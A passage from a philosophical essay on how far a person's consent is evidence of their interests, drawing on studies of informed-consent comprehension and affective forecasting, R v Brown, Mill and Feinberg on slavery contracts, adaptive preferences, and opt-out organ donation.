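How easy it is to refuse matters in a similar way. Alison, who let Bert come to her party because she felt awkward, would probably have said yes to almost anyone who asked. If she had managed to say no, Bert could have been quite sure that she did not want him there. A surgeon who makes it easier to refuse will hear yes less often, but she will learn more from each yes. Fear has the opposite effect. The terrified patient turns down most operations that would help him, so the surgeon learns little from his no and should take his yes seriously.

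Consent is also better evidence when the person has had the experience before. Vincent, another patient in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, agrees to a muscle biopsy while picturing the thin needle used to take blood. The real needle is much wider, and he would have refused if he had seen it. If his doctor asks to do a second biopsy, his answer will be far better evidence of how much he minds. A patient deciding on a second round of chemotherapy also has this kind of experience, but nobody can get it before having a leg amputated.

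Time to reflect makes a person's answer better evidence of their interests when the first answer comes from shock or a passing mood. A woman who refuses treatment an hour after her diagnosis may accept it a few days later, once she has slept and talked to her brother. If she still refuses, her doctor can be more confident that panic did not cause the refusal. But the second refusal adds less evidence than the first, because a misunderstanding behind the first can easily persist.

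### What people understand when they sign

Researchers can't calculate a likelihood ratio from a consent form, but they have often tested what signers understood. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of 135 groups of people, mostly adult trial participants but also many parents of child patients. About 76 per cent understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and 67 per cent understood its risks and side-effects. Only 55 per cent could name at least one risk, and 52 per cent understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. The researchers found no improvement over 30 years.

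Some of this is forgetting. Researchers questioned people immediately after they consented in some of the studies, but months or years later in others. A later review, *The reality of informed consent*, found even less understanding and concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to.

In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025) questioned patients at a hospital in Leipzig after their conversation with the anaesthetist, so forgetting can't explain much of what they found. Patients had to name the type of anaesthetic, at least one risk the anaesthetist had mentioned, and any alternatives they had discussed. Of the 366 patients in the comparison, 197 got at least one answer wrong. This is a strict standard, since a patient who can't recall an alternative may still understand everything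 that matters to her. But the anaesthetists thought the patient had understood in 95.3 per cent of the cases where the patient got everything right and in 94.4 per cent of the cases where she did not, which gives their judgement that a patient had understood a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. Doctors who want to know which consents to discount would do better to ask patients a few questions than to rely on their own impressions.

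The length of the conversation didn't show how much patients understood either. The median was 17 minutes for patients who got everything right and 16 for the others. A patient's own claim to have understood is also weak evidence. In *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients*, a small survey at a hospital in Lahore, almost every file contained a signed form, and 32 patients (64 per cent) said they had fully understood what staff told them, but only four patients in the survey had received any information about the risks.

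Better consent forms sometimes improve patients' understanding. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* reviews forms written for a single operation. Barritt and colleagues (2010) added such forms to the standard one for two orthopaedic operations, and patients' understanding rose from 57 to 81 per cent for one and from 58 to 82 per cent for the other. But in a randomised trial with 100 urology patients, Finch and colleagues (2009) found that a procedure-specific form improved patients' estimates of how likely they were to need another operation, but not their understanding of how likely their symptoms were to improve.

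A patient who understands little about an operation may still be much better off having it. But if a man consents to hernia surgery without being able to name a single risk, his ignorance moves the likelihood ratio of his consent towards 1, so his surgeon has to rely more on what she already had reason to believe.

### Choosing something you do not expect to enjoy

Patients who fully understand an operation may still choose it for reasons other than their own happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people in the United States about imaginary choices, such as one between a job that paid $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 with six. They asked most people both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, and asked others only one question.

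On average, choice and expected happiness matched 83 per cent of the time. The mismatches usually went in the same direction. In every scenario that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. In a Denver doctor's waiting room, for example, 12 per cent of people chose the better-paid job although they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. When students chose between an apple and an orange, where there was little to consider except enjoyment, the two answers conflicted only 5 per cent of the time.

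The match was worst in scenarios modelled on students' own important decisions. In one, students at Cornell University said whether they would follow their interests or take a more practical career path. Among those who expected one path to make them happier than the other, 70 per cent chose the practical career, but half of these expected that following their interests would have made them happier. Of the 30 per cent who chose to follow their interests, nine in ten expected to be happier that way. So a student's choice of the practical career would be weak evidence that she expected to be happier in it, while a choice to follow her interests would be strong evidence that she expected to be happier doing so.

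The mismatches may arise because people have goals other than happiness. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the students' choices, more than eleven other considerations combined. But a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status also helped predict choices after the researchers controlled for expected happiness. People may also be making a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues note that the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argued that when people choose, they give too much weight to things they can measure, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel.

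How much consent shows depends heavily on which explanation is right. A hedonist has to discount the choice of the practical career under either explanation, because a student who gives up happiness for purpose has still given up welfare. Someone who thinks purpose is good for people in its own right has to discount the choice only if the student was simply dazzled by the salary.

The study has two main limits. First, the choices were imaginary, and the students might have chosen differently with real jobs at stake. Second, asking the same person both questions may have encouraged different answers. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each.

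### Predicting how one will feel

Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they expected to feel, and such expectations, which psychologists call *affective forecasts*, are often wrong. Many experiments have found that people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings, an error called the *impact bias*. For example, American college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. People also tend to forget how quickly they get used to things.

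Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that psychologists had exaggerated the problem by asking one question before the event and a different one afterwards. Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, they asked students how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 9, if Barack Obama won. A few days after he won, they asked some students how happy they felt in general. John McCain's supporters were much happier than they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were less happy. The researchers asked other students how happy they were about Obama's victory. Among these students, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

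The correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.89 for feelings about the victory and only 0.30 for feelings in general. The first figure slightly overstates the students' ability to predict their feelings, because it combines supporters of both candidates, and anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have guessed roughly how she would feel about the result. But the researchers also found that when they asked people to predict how happy they would be "in general", at least three-quarters thought this meant how happy they would be about the election.

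They then combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. Overestimation averaged 0.55 standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. It was 0.80 when researchers waited before asking people how they felt in general, and 0.37 when they waited but asked how people felt about the event itself. The 0.37 figure was too uncertain to rule out zero, partly because few studies had used that method. When researchers asked about the event straight after it happened, people did not overestimate on average.

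Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, two of the psychologists whose work Levine and colleagues had challenged, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out many studies that contradicted their claim, classifying studies badly and miscoding others, and argued that the claim lost its support once these errors were corrected.

Later evidence suggests that how accurately people predict their feelings depends on what they are predicting. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) followed 643 students waiting for exam grades and 706 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. People predicted how intensely they would feel about the event more accurately than how often they would feel that way or how the event would affect their mood. Their overestimates of the effect on mood also grew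 over time. Lench and Levine belong to one side of the dispute, but both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness.

This error is the more worrying one for consent. A patient deciding whether to have a painful injection can probably predict fairly well how she will feel about the needle. But to decide whether to have a colostomy, which would leave her with a bag on her abdomen to collect waste, she needs to predict how her life will feel in two years, and people are worst at that kind of forecast.

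Even so, overestimating does not always lead to a bad choice. According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, people can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant. If someone exaggerates the pleasure of a trip to Rome and a trip to Oslo by the same amount, she will still pick the one she would enjoy more. But she can choose wrongly if she exaggerates one option more than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient expects a colostomy to lower her happiness by 6 points and her untreated bowel disease to lower it by 4. If she would get used to the colostomy and lose only 2 points, but would never get used to the disease and would lose the full 4, she will refuse an operation that would have made her happier.

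### Whether anyone else would do better

People misjudge their future feelings, but outsiders may misjudge those feelings even more. A patient's poor forecast may still be the best one available, so people's errors alone don't show that someone else should decide for them. Mill's argument from self-knowledge depends on this comparison.

In the calculation at the start, the surgeon's own judgement puts her at 0.6. A well-informed no should outweigh that judgement, while a no from the terrified patient leaves her at exactly 0.5. If she started at 0.95, even a well-informed no would bring her down only to about 0.73. On the evidence view, she would then have some reason to think the patient mistaken, though on the authority view she would still have to stop. But starting at 0.95 is hard to justify. Even if 95 per cent of patients live longer after an operation, it may not be good for 95 per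 cent of them, since some may care more about other things, as C did.

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) tested how well women could predict their enjoyment of a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. The women who saw the rating made better predictions, which is sometimes taken to show that strangers know us better than we know ourselves. A second experiment found the same for reactions to an evaluation by a fellow student. The samples were small, 25 for the dates and 88 for the evaluations, but the speed-date result makes sense because the other woman had met the man, and the photograph left out most of what makes a date enjoyable.

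The women on the dates still made their own predictions, and they had better information because the other woman reported how she had felt herself, rather than guessing how someone else would feel. This gives little reason to let doctors decide for patients. A surgeon could use the same method by telling a patient how earlier patients felt a year after the operation, and the patient's answer would probably become better evidence of her interests. She may need some persuading to rely on those reports, though, because the participants in both experiments wrongly believed that they would predict better from information about the event itself.

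The comparison matters most for disability. Disabled people often rate their own lives higher than other people expect. The research on forecasting suggests one reason. A sighted person who imagines being blind may picture the frightening first weeks, and think about not seeing rather than about work, meals and family. Lench and colleagues note that even a serious disability affects people's general happiness less over time.

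A doctor without the disability can easily make this mistake about a disabled patient, which is a strong reason to ask the patient how good her life is rather than guess. But someone who is not yet disabled can make the same mistake about her own future. C knew better than his surgeon how much he cared about keeping both feet, but he had never lived without one, and people who had lost a foot knew more about what that was like.

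Their ratings may also mislead. A man who uses a wheelchair may rate his life 8 out of 10 because he compares it with the lives of other wheelchair users, or because he has learned to expect less, a form of adaptive preference. Researchers can avoid some of this by asking people how they feel at random moments during the day, which does not require them to compare their lives with anyone else's. But this measures only feelings, so it would miss what matters to a desire theorist, such as whether the man still badly wants to walk.

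Outsiders can also underestimate how bad another person's life is. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that we tend to undervalue relief from conditions that people do not get used to, and gives mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples. So a healthy surgeon may overestimate how bad it would be for a patient to lose a leg and underestimate how bad it would be for her to spend another ten years in pain. If she has already lived with that pain for years and asks him to amputate, she knows what the pain is like far better than he does, and both of them could learn what life is like after the operation from people who have had it.

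## When people consent to what harms them

A patient can agree to an operation that will leave him worse off. This may happen because his consent is flawed, because he accepts a loss for the sake of something he values more, or because he misjudges what is good for him.

Omar agrees to let a surgeon cut out a lump because he misheard the diagnosis and thinks it is cancer. It is a harmless cyst, so he would get a scar and miss a week of work for no benefit. His consent is defective because he is wrong about what the operation is for. The surgeon has no valid consent to weigh against his interests, and she should correct his mistake and ask again.

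Ruth gives a kidney to her brother, knowing that she will have weeks of pain, a small risk of dying and no medical benefit. Whether she ends up worse off overall depends on what welfare is. A desire theorist will consider how badly she wants her brother to live, and a hedonist will consider how she would have felt if he had died. If she gave the kidney to a stranger, it would be easier to believe that her own life went worse. But even then she would have made no mistake, because she never thought donating was the best thing for her.

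Leo is short and pays a surgeon to lengthen his legs. The surgeon cuts through the bones and draws the ends apart over several months while new bone fills the gap. Leo understands the pain, the cost and the risks. He only wants to be happier, and he expects that being taller will change his life. Two years later he is used to his new height and no happier than before, and his knees hurt on the stairs. He probably made one of the forecasting errors that psychologists have documented. He validly consented to the operation, but it was bad for him by his own standard, happiness. Leo's case is the only one here in which valid consent and interests clearly conflict.

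How many people are like Leo depends on what valid consent requires. Hurtig, who doubted that anyone could validly consent to an ugly facial tattoo, would probably say that Leo lacked relevant knowledge, which would put him in the same position as Omar. Making the requirements this strict removes the conflict, but the surgeon would then have to say that a competent adult who understood everything she told him had not really consented, because he was going to be disappointed.

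A surgeon often cannot tell which of these patients she has. She can check for a misunderstanding fairly easily by asking the patient what he thinks the operation is for. Distinguishing a sacrifice from a mistake is harder, because she has to find out what he cares about. If she considers only health, she will think Ruth is as mistaken as Leo.

### R v Brown

English judges have had to decide whether someone can consent to an injury that has no medical purpose. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), usually called R v Brown. A group of men had met in private for sadomasochism, in which people get sexual pleasure from inflicting or receiving pain. They beat, cut and branded one another. The men receiving the pain had code words for when they could no longer bear it. None of them suffered permanent injury or complained to the police, who found out while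 investigating something else. The trial judge ruled that consent was no defence. Five of the men pleaded guilty and then appealed. The Lords upheld their convictions by three votes to two.

All five men had admitted assault causing actual bodily harm. This covers any hurt that interferes with someone's health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling", so it need not be serious. Lord Jauncey held that consent makes a lesser blow lawful but is no defence to a charge of actual bodily harm unless the injury falls under a recognised exception, such as organised sport or reasonable surgery. Lord Templeman thought the court could decide whether to add an exception for sadomasochism only by considering policy and the public interest, and he refused to add one.

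Some of Lord Templeman's reasons concerned the quality of the consent. He said the men had used drink and drugs to obtain it and that some of those they hurt were youths whose consent was "dubious or worthless". In one case it was unclear whether a man had agreed to a second branding. If Lord Templeman was right about these people, their position was like Omar's. He also thought the practices were dangerous, because they risked infection and nobody could predict how badly someone would be hurt. But he went further, calling pleasure in inflicting pain evil and saying society must protect itself against a "cult of violence". E-Law Resources' *R v Brown* reproduces a passage in which Lord Lowry added that a more relaxed law would encourage conduct that did nothing for family life or the welfare of society.

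Lord Mustill, dissenting, thought the case was about private sexual relations, not violence. He found no good enough public interest reason to treat what the men had done as a crime under an Act of 1861, though he did not ask the other judges to approve of it. Lord Slynn, also dissenting, held that adults could consent to acts in private that did not cause serious injury, and that Parliament should decide whether to change this. According to The Student Lawyer's *R v Brown 20 Years On*, some critics think the majority objected to gay sadomasochism in particular. R v Wilson, decided three years later, gives them some support. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a husband who had branded his initials on his wife's buttocks with a hot knife at her request, comparing the branding to tattooing.

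Boxing is also hard to reconcile with the result in Brown. Lord Templeman said only that the courts had accepted boxing, "rightly or wrongly". Lord Jauncey said sport was an exception because injuries are incidental to its main purpose. That is true of football, but a boxer can win by knocking his opponent unconscious, and years of blows to the head can damage the brain. If judges ranked activities by how much they harmed the people who consented, they would worry more about boxing than about a beating that left no lasting mark. Lord Mustill thought boxing stood outside the ordinary law of violence simply because society chose to tolerate it.

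Surgery is usually good for the patient, but a living kidney donor like Ruth consents to an operation that physically harms her. The surgeon cuts into a healthy woman and leaves her with one kidney. English law allows this because of the operation's purpose.

Lancaster University's *How the law enables the use of the so-called ‘rough sex defence’* describes a case in which purpose also mattered. A woman died of septicaemia after her partner's signet ring cut her during sex. The court distinguished the case from Brown because the man had not intended any injury, and it treated him more leniently than the defendants in Brown even though she suffered far more than anyone in that case.

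So the courts consider how bad an act was for the person who agreed to it, but they give at least as much weight to whether someone meant to cause the injury and whether the public has reason to allow the activity. The talk of degradation in *Brown* suggests another possible ground for limiting consent, which *Consent to Harm* (2009) takes up. Perhaps nobody can consent to a violation of her dignity, even if it does her no physical harm. That would limit consent without showing that the person had misjudged her interests.

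Someone who holds the authority view can accept the result in Brown. *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey 2018) gives the example of a woman who lets someone burn a beautiful painting she owns. Burning it does not wrong her, but it may still be wrong to destroy a great work of art. Similarly, a competent man's consent may settle whether a beating wrongs him without settling whether the state may forbid it.

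### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave, even willingly. Mill usually wanted others to leave voluntary choices alone, partly because he thought that what a person chooses is likely to be desirable, or at least bearable, to him. But a man who sells himself gives up every later choice, so enforcing the sale would defeat the purpose of respecting his decisions, which was to let him run his own life.

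Mill's remark about what choices indicate suggests a further reason. A man who hates his job can resign, so each day he turns up is some new evidence that he finds it bearable. A man who has signed himself into slavery cannot leave, so his continued work is not evidence of this. His signature has to serve as evidence even forty years later, when he may have a different master or different wishes.

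The American philosopher Joel Feinberg replied to Mill in *Harm to Self* (1986), part of a four-volume work on what the state may make a crime. Dworkin (2011) explains in *Harm and the Volenti Principle* that Feinberg thought the criminal law needed only two principles, one against harming others and one against certain kinds of offensive conduct. Feinberg therefore could not justify forbidding a contract on the ground that it was bad for the person who signed it. He also did not think Mill could avoid this problem by appealing to the slave's future freedom. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, quotes him as saying that a person's future options are part of his well-being, like his health. If we may not overrule a competent man to protect his health, we may not do so to protect his options.

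Feinberg looked instead at whether people who sell themselves into slavery really choose to. Few would do so unless they were desperate, deceived or disturbed, and officials who tried to pick out the exceptions would make mistakes. It may therefore be safest for the state to presume that no such contract is voluntary.

As an invented example, suppose psychiatrists have a test that everyone who is choosing voluntarily passes, along with 10 per cent of those who are not. Of 1,000 people who ask for tattoos, 950 are choosing voluntarily. They all pass, and so do 5 of the other 50, so almost everyone who passes chose voluntarily. Now suppose that of 1,000 people who offer to sell themselves into slavery, only 50 are choosing voluntarily. They all pass, but so do 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of those who pass did not choose voluntarily. The test is therefore reliable enough to use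 for tattoos but not for slavery.

Soft paternalism was supposed only to check whether choices are voluntary, and Pope objects that Feinberg stretched it to cover interference that is really hard paternalism. Feinberg wanted stronger proof of voluntariness for more dangerous choices, so he may have let the danger itself justify interference, when officially only a lack of voluntariness could. The tattoo figures support a partial reply. If people rarely make a certain choice voluntarily, its danger is a sign that something may be wrong with their consent. But if a perfect test showed that a particular man understood the contract, was under no pressure and still wanted to sign, Feinberg would have no objection on the man's own behalf, while someone who wanted to protect his welfare would object as strongly as before.

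Feinberg later partly retreated from this position. According to Pope, he held in *Harm to Self* that respecting a person's right to decide for himself usually also serves his good, and that when the two conflict, the right always takes precedence, provided the choice is truly voluntary. Two years later he conceded that a person's own good always gives the state some reason to interfere, though rarely a sufficient one.

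Pope thinks it is sometimes enough, and would allow hard paternalism under seven conditions. Among other things, there must be strong evidence that the interference would prevent significant harm and would probably succeed, the harm it prevents must outweigh the harm it does, and there must be no less restrictive alternative. The person must also have little interest in deciding the matter for himself, or a strong but irrational interest in doing so. Leo's surgeon would struggle to show any of this beforehand. She might suspect that he would be disappointed, but she could easily be wrong, since some people may well be happier after such an operation.

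### Whether consent lets the other person ignore the harm

A competent patient's consent does not oblige anyone to operate on him. It is less clear whether his surgeon may disregard the harm she expects once he has agreed. The legal philosopher Michelle Dempsey argues that valid consent gives the other person an *exclusionary permission*, a permission to disregard certain reasons. Healey illustrates Dempsey's view with a punch. The pain it would cause you is normally a reason for me not to punch you. If you consent, I may decide whether to punch you without considering your pain.

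On this account, Leo's surgeon may disregard the months of pain she expects him to suffer, but she does not have to. If the harm looks serious, she can still treat it as a reason against operating and decline because of it. Leo's consent also does not let her disregard reasons unrelated to his welfare, such as another patient's more urgent need for the operating theatre.

Dempsey also describes two kinds of case in which consent doesn't make an act innocent. In one, the person acting doesn't care about the consent, like the nurse who would have drugged Nadia whatever Nadia had decided. In the other, he acts for sadistic reasons. The sadism exception fits the rest of her account, since a man who hits someone because it will hurt is not leaving the pain out of his reasons. It also comes close to what Lord Templeman said about cruelty. But it would apply only to men who wanted the others to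 suffer, not to men who wanted to give willing partners an experience they enjoyed.

Healey objects that Dempsey ties consent to the wrong reasons. Buying the last cinema ticket may damage your interests, especially if you need to see the film for a school project, but I do not need your consent to buy it. I do need your consent to take a swab from your mouth while you are asleep, even though this does you no harm. Healey concludes that consent cancels a right and does not work directly on reasons of welfare.

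On Healey's account, a patient's right not to be cut normally means that the surgeon may not consider either the good an operation would do him or the pain it would cause. Once he consents, she can consider both, but she still needs a positive reason to operate, since his consent does not supply one. Healey imagines that I can save someone else from a much worse injury by punching you, with your consent. I should then weigh your pain against that injury, and I may punch you because the injury matters more. Ruth's surgeon is in much the same position. For Leo's surgeon, the reasons against operating might outweigh the reasons for it, even though Leo has given up his right to object.

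Healey adds that a patient can consent to an act and still have a complaint about it. Suppose he agrees to either of two procedures, and the surgeon thinks one is much better for him. If she performs the other, she breaks her duty of care and wrongs him, even though he consented to it.

So Dempsey would let Leo's surgeon disregard the expected harm, while Healey would have her weigh it. Healey's view fits medicine better. We would think badly of a surgeon who said her patient's pain no longer concerned her because he had signed a form. Dempsey's view seems more natural for sport. A boxer who stopped before each punch to consider his opponent's pain would box badly, and his opponent probably would not welcome the concern.

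### Preferences that come from injustice

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill described a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job without giving much weight to her own friendships. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and she thinks serving her family is a woman's proper role.

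The deferential wife in Hill's example is competent, nobody is threatening her, and she knows what her husband will ask of her. She consents by the usual tests, and a hedonist might find nothing wrong with her life. Hill objected that she does not understand, or does not take seriously, that she is her husband's moral equal. He argued that when people consent because they underestimate their own moral status, their consent does not release others from their obligations to them.

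Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when restricted options, pressure or injustice have shaped it. An old example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and persuades himself that they are sour. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, asks when such preferences weaken consent. In one of his examples, a young woman most wants to compose great music, but she learns that she lacks the talent, takes up philosophy, and comes to prefer it even to the life of a great composer. In another, a woman in a very conservative society eats too little so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need, and she prefers it that way.

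Enoch first sets aside people who choose the best of several bad options. A woman might agree to become a man's third wife because her community treats unmarried women badly, although she would much rather be someone's only wife. Her preference for marrying over staying single is entirely her own, and taking the marriage away without giving her anything better would leave her worse off. But she has not consented to having such poor options, and her agreement to marry does not excuse the people who limited them.

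The woman who goes hungry is different because the unfair arrangement has shaped what she wants. Enoch looks at how she came to have this preference. If injustice towards her shaped it in the appropriate way, her choice is not fully her own, and her consent may lack its usual force. Asking whether she endorses the preference does not help, because even wholehearted endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. The content of the preference is not decisive either. In a society where nobody expected this of women, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, and the choice could be fully hers.

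The would-be composer passes this test, because nobody wronged her by making her less talented. If she gives you her instruments, you may keep them. But if a teacher had turned her against music by lying about her prospects, her gift might not fully entitle you to keep them. Enoch treats this as a matter of degree. A preference is less a person's own if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in shaping it. The person can also make the preference her own later, perhaps by seeing where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

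It is hard to say what "the appropriate way" is. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with little but a piano. He grows to love playing and keeps it up after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice, and without it he would not have this preference, yet the preference seems to be his own. Enoch thinks the injustice is incidental to his love of the piano, but he admits he has no general account of which causes count.

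In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew says he thinks how someone forms a preference under unjust pressure matters. In his first example, a visitor admires an ornament on your shelf, and you offer it as a gift because you always want other people to have what they want. You are like this because your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself, and it was safer to stop wanting things than to pretend you didn't want them. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without your offer.

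Pettigrew then imagines that you have an illness that will leave you unable to work. An operation may cure you or kill you, and you choose to have it. But everyone from your teachers to the novelists you read has taught you that only productive lives are worth anything. He thinks your consent is again less than fully effective.

In Pettigrew's third case, Holt has never wanted children. Holt's partner and an unjust society press for a child, and Holt gives in to avoid the penalties. Raising the child changes what Holt cares about. Imaginative games that once seemed dull now seem a way to grow close. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would not have wanted a second child without the earlier injustice.

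He argues that the cases differ because each mechanism leaves a different amount of freedom. The punishments left you little room to decide what to want. The one-sided teaching may have left you room, but not the other ways of thinking you needed to use it. Holt was forced into close contact with a child, but could still pay attention to what parenthood was like and make up their own mind about it. The same explanation applies to Enoch's piano case.

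But attention may not be enough. The woman who goes hungry sees her family eat every day, and she may have come to see each meal as an act of love. If she has never met anyone who lives differently, she still lacks what you lacked in the surgery case. Holt's change may be partly self-protection, since Holt cannot give the child back and it would be convenient to enjoy being a parent. An outsider would find it very hard to tell how much of the change is self-protection, and even Holt might not know.

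Adaptive preferences also make consent weaker evidence. Your offer of the ornament, like Alison's yes to Bert, is almost no evidence of your interests, because you would have offered the visitor anything he admired. This holds even if nobody treated you unjustly and you were born eager to please. Injustice matters more on the authority view, because it bears on whether the decision was really yours.

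### Whether it is insulting to discount them

Many people find it offensive to say that an oppressed woman's choices are not fully her own, because others have already treated her as less than an equal, and now a philosopher who has probably never met her says that she does not really decide things for herself.

Enoch replies that her choice does not give her life the value that choosing usually does, and that the people who wronged her are at fault for this. He does not deny that she is an agent or that she is responsible for what she does. Similarly, it is no insult to say that someone with only one job open to him had little chance to choose his career. Enoch adds that a philosopher can believe something without announcing it, and that if saying it aloud would do damage, that is a reason to keep quiet but not to think it false.

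This works better for a philosopher than for a doctor. A doctor who refuses to go by a patient's yes because of how her parents raised her is judging her choice, however tactfully he puts it. Enoch accepts something close to this. He distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word, and he thinks people with adaptive preferences still have a claim to the last word. If a woman says that she really does want to marry and that it is nobody else's business, refusing to accept her answer can violate that claim.

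He also warns that outsiders will find it hard to learn how someone formed a preference, and that the questions they would have to ask may be unacceptable. Someone whose wishes were shaped by injustice can look exactly like someone making the best of bad options. An official who mistakes the second for the first may take away the best option that person has.

Enoch's conclusion is therefore only that the history of such a preference weakens one of the reasons against interfering with the person who has it. That history is not itself a reason to interfere, and other reasons against interfering, such as the likelihood of making things worse, may still be decisive. A doctor can accept this, give less weight to a patient's consent when he estimates her interests, and still leave the decision to her.

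### Short of overriding consent

Someone who doubts that an act will benefit the person who agreed to it can usually address that doubt without taking over the decision.

The simplest response is to wait. Rees and Ichikawa note in *The limits of consent* that reputable tattooists will not tattoo people who are drunk. A customer who comes back sober the next day and still wants the tattoo has lost very little by waiting. Wright, in *Clicking Through Consent*, cites an American rule that gives people who buy from door-to-door sellers three days to change their minds. The rule is slightly paternalistic because buyers cannot waive this right, but those who still want what they bought can keep it.

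Wright would go much further and have courts rely less on consent and more on people's basic interests, partly because people sign contracts with little idea of what is in them. But consent to an unread contract is defective, so such contracts give us much weaker reason to distrust Ruth than to distrust a click on "I accept".

Waiting helps when someone has consented because of drink, shock or a persuasive salesman. It would not have helped Leo, who had wanted to be taller for years. He needed to hear from people who had already had the operation, including some who regretted it. Waiting three days would also be little help to someone who learned as a child never to want anything. A visitor who suspects this could say how good the ornament looks where it is and ask whether its owner would miss it.

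When someone is choosing the best of several bad options, offering a better one is more useful than arguing. A charity worker who meets the woman who goes hungry could argue with her about her upbringing or bring enough food for everyone. If she eats once there is plenty, she was probably making the best of a shortage. If she still gives her share away, he has learned that the shortage was not the whole explanation, without forcing her to do anything.

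Finally, one can decline to take part. The visitor can leave the ornament on the shelf, and Leo's surgeon can tell him that she does not want to break healthy bones for this. Neither overrides anyone, since consent permits an act without requiring it. Enoch thinks we also have less reason to help with a choice that injustice has shaped than with one that is fully a person's own. But declining can have much the same effect as forbidding. Although Leo can look for another surgeon, a patient in a town with only one may not be able to. That surgeon should be more confident that the operation would be a mistake before she turns the patient away.

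## What missing consent means: refusal, silence and failure to ask

Omar, Ruth and Leo agreed to their operations, but often the person an act would affect has not agreed to it. What others should conclude from that depends on the reason. Suppose a nurse is giving flu vaccines on a ward. Ivan listens to her explanation and says no. Mei gets a form to return if she wants the vaccine, but never returns it. Tom is awake and alert, and the nurse vaccinates him without speaking to him. Grace is sedated and will not wake until the nurse has gone home.

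Ivan's refusal is evidence about his interests, and may be strong evidence. With the earlier figures for a well-informed patient, a no lowers the probability that a procedure is good for him from 0.6 to 0.18. Mei's silence is harder to read, because she may not want the vaccine or may have lost the form. Grace would be silent whatever she wanted, so her silence shows nothing. The nurse also learns nothing about Tom by not asking him. But if she skipped the question because she expected him to refuse, a colleague who found this out would have some reason to think the vaccine was bad for him.

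On the authority view, Ivan has settled the matter. Mei has not given permission, unless she knew that silence would count as a yes. The nurse has wronged Tom by making a decision for him when he was there to make it himself. She has not ignored any decision of Grace's and could not ask her for one, so if she may vaccinate Grace at all, something other than Grace's consent today has to justify it. The same is true of an infant or a dog, except that the nurse could wait for Grace to wake up.

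### When silence gives permission

A chairwoman says that the next meeting will move to Tuesday unless anyone objects. She waits, and nobody speaks. The members who heard her have agreed to Tuesday, because they knew what their silence would mean and could easily have objected. A member who was outside on the phone was also silent, but she has not agreed, because she did not hear the proposal.

Governments face this problem on a large scale with organ donation. Under an *opt-in* law, surgeons may take a dead person's organs only if she, or in many places her family, agreed. Under an *opt-out* law, also called presumed consent, surgeons may take the organs unless she objected. Donation does nothing for the donor's health, and a hedonist would say nothing done to her body after death can affect her welfare. A desire theorist may think it can, if she cared what happened to her body. Her silence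 is therefore mainly evidence of what she wanted.

In *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, Manson describes explicit consent as an act of knowingly setting aside a right, and notes that failing to opt out may show only ignorance or inertia. The American Medical Association says that doctors could ethically rely on silence only if people knew their consent would be presumed and had an easy and effective way to record a refusal. Doctors would also have to check that no refusal was recorded and that the family knew of no objection. The chairwoman met roughly these conditions.

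Some defenders of opt-out laws say that silence is actual consent when such conditions hold. Others think the laws should not rest on presumed consent. Den Hartogh (2011), in *In the best interests of the deceased*, points out that presumed consent depends on treating consent as a state of mind, which he thinks is a mistake. If he is right, a woman who would have liked to donate but never said so has not consented, however sure we are of what she wanted. He thinks a more promising comparison is with an emergency patient who cannot answer and whom doctors treat in her best interests.

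### Counting mistakes about people's wishes

Michael Gill defends opt-out laws for organ donation without claiming that silent people have consented. In *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* (Gill 2004), he accepts that under these laws surgeons will sometimes take organs from people who did not want to donate. But under opt-in laws, surgeons leave organs in people who did want to donate. Gill argues that the first mistake is unfortunate but morally no worse than the second, so governments should choose the policy that leads to fewer mistakes in total. He thinks this would be an opt-out law in the United States.

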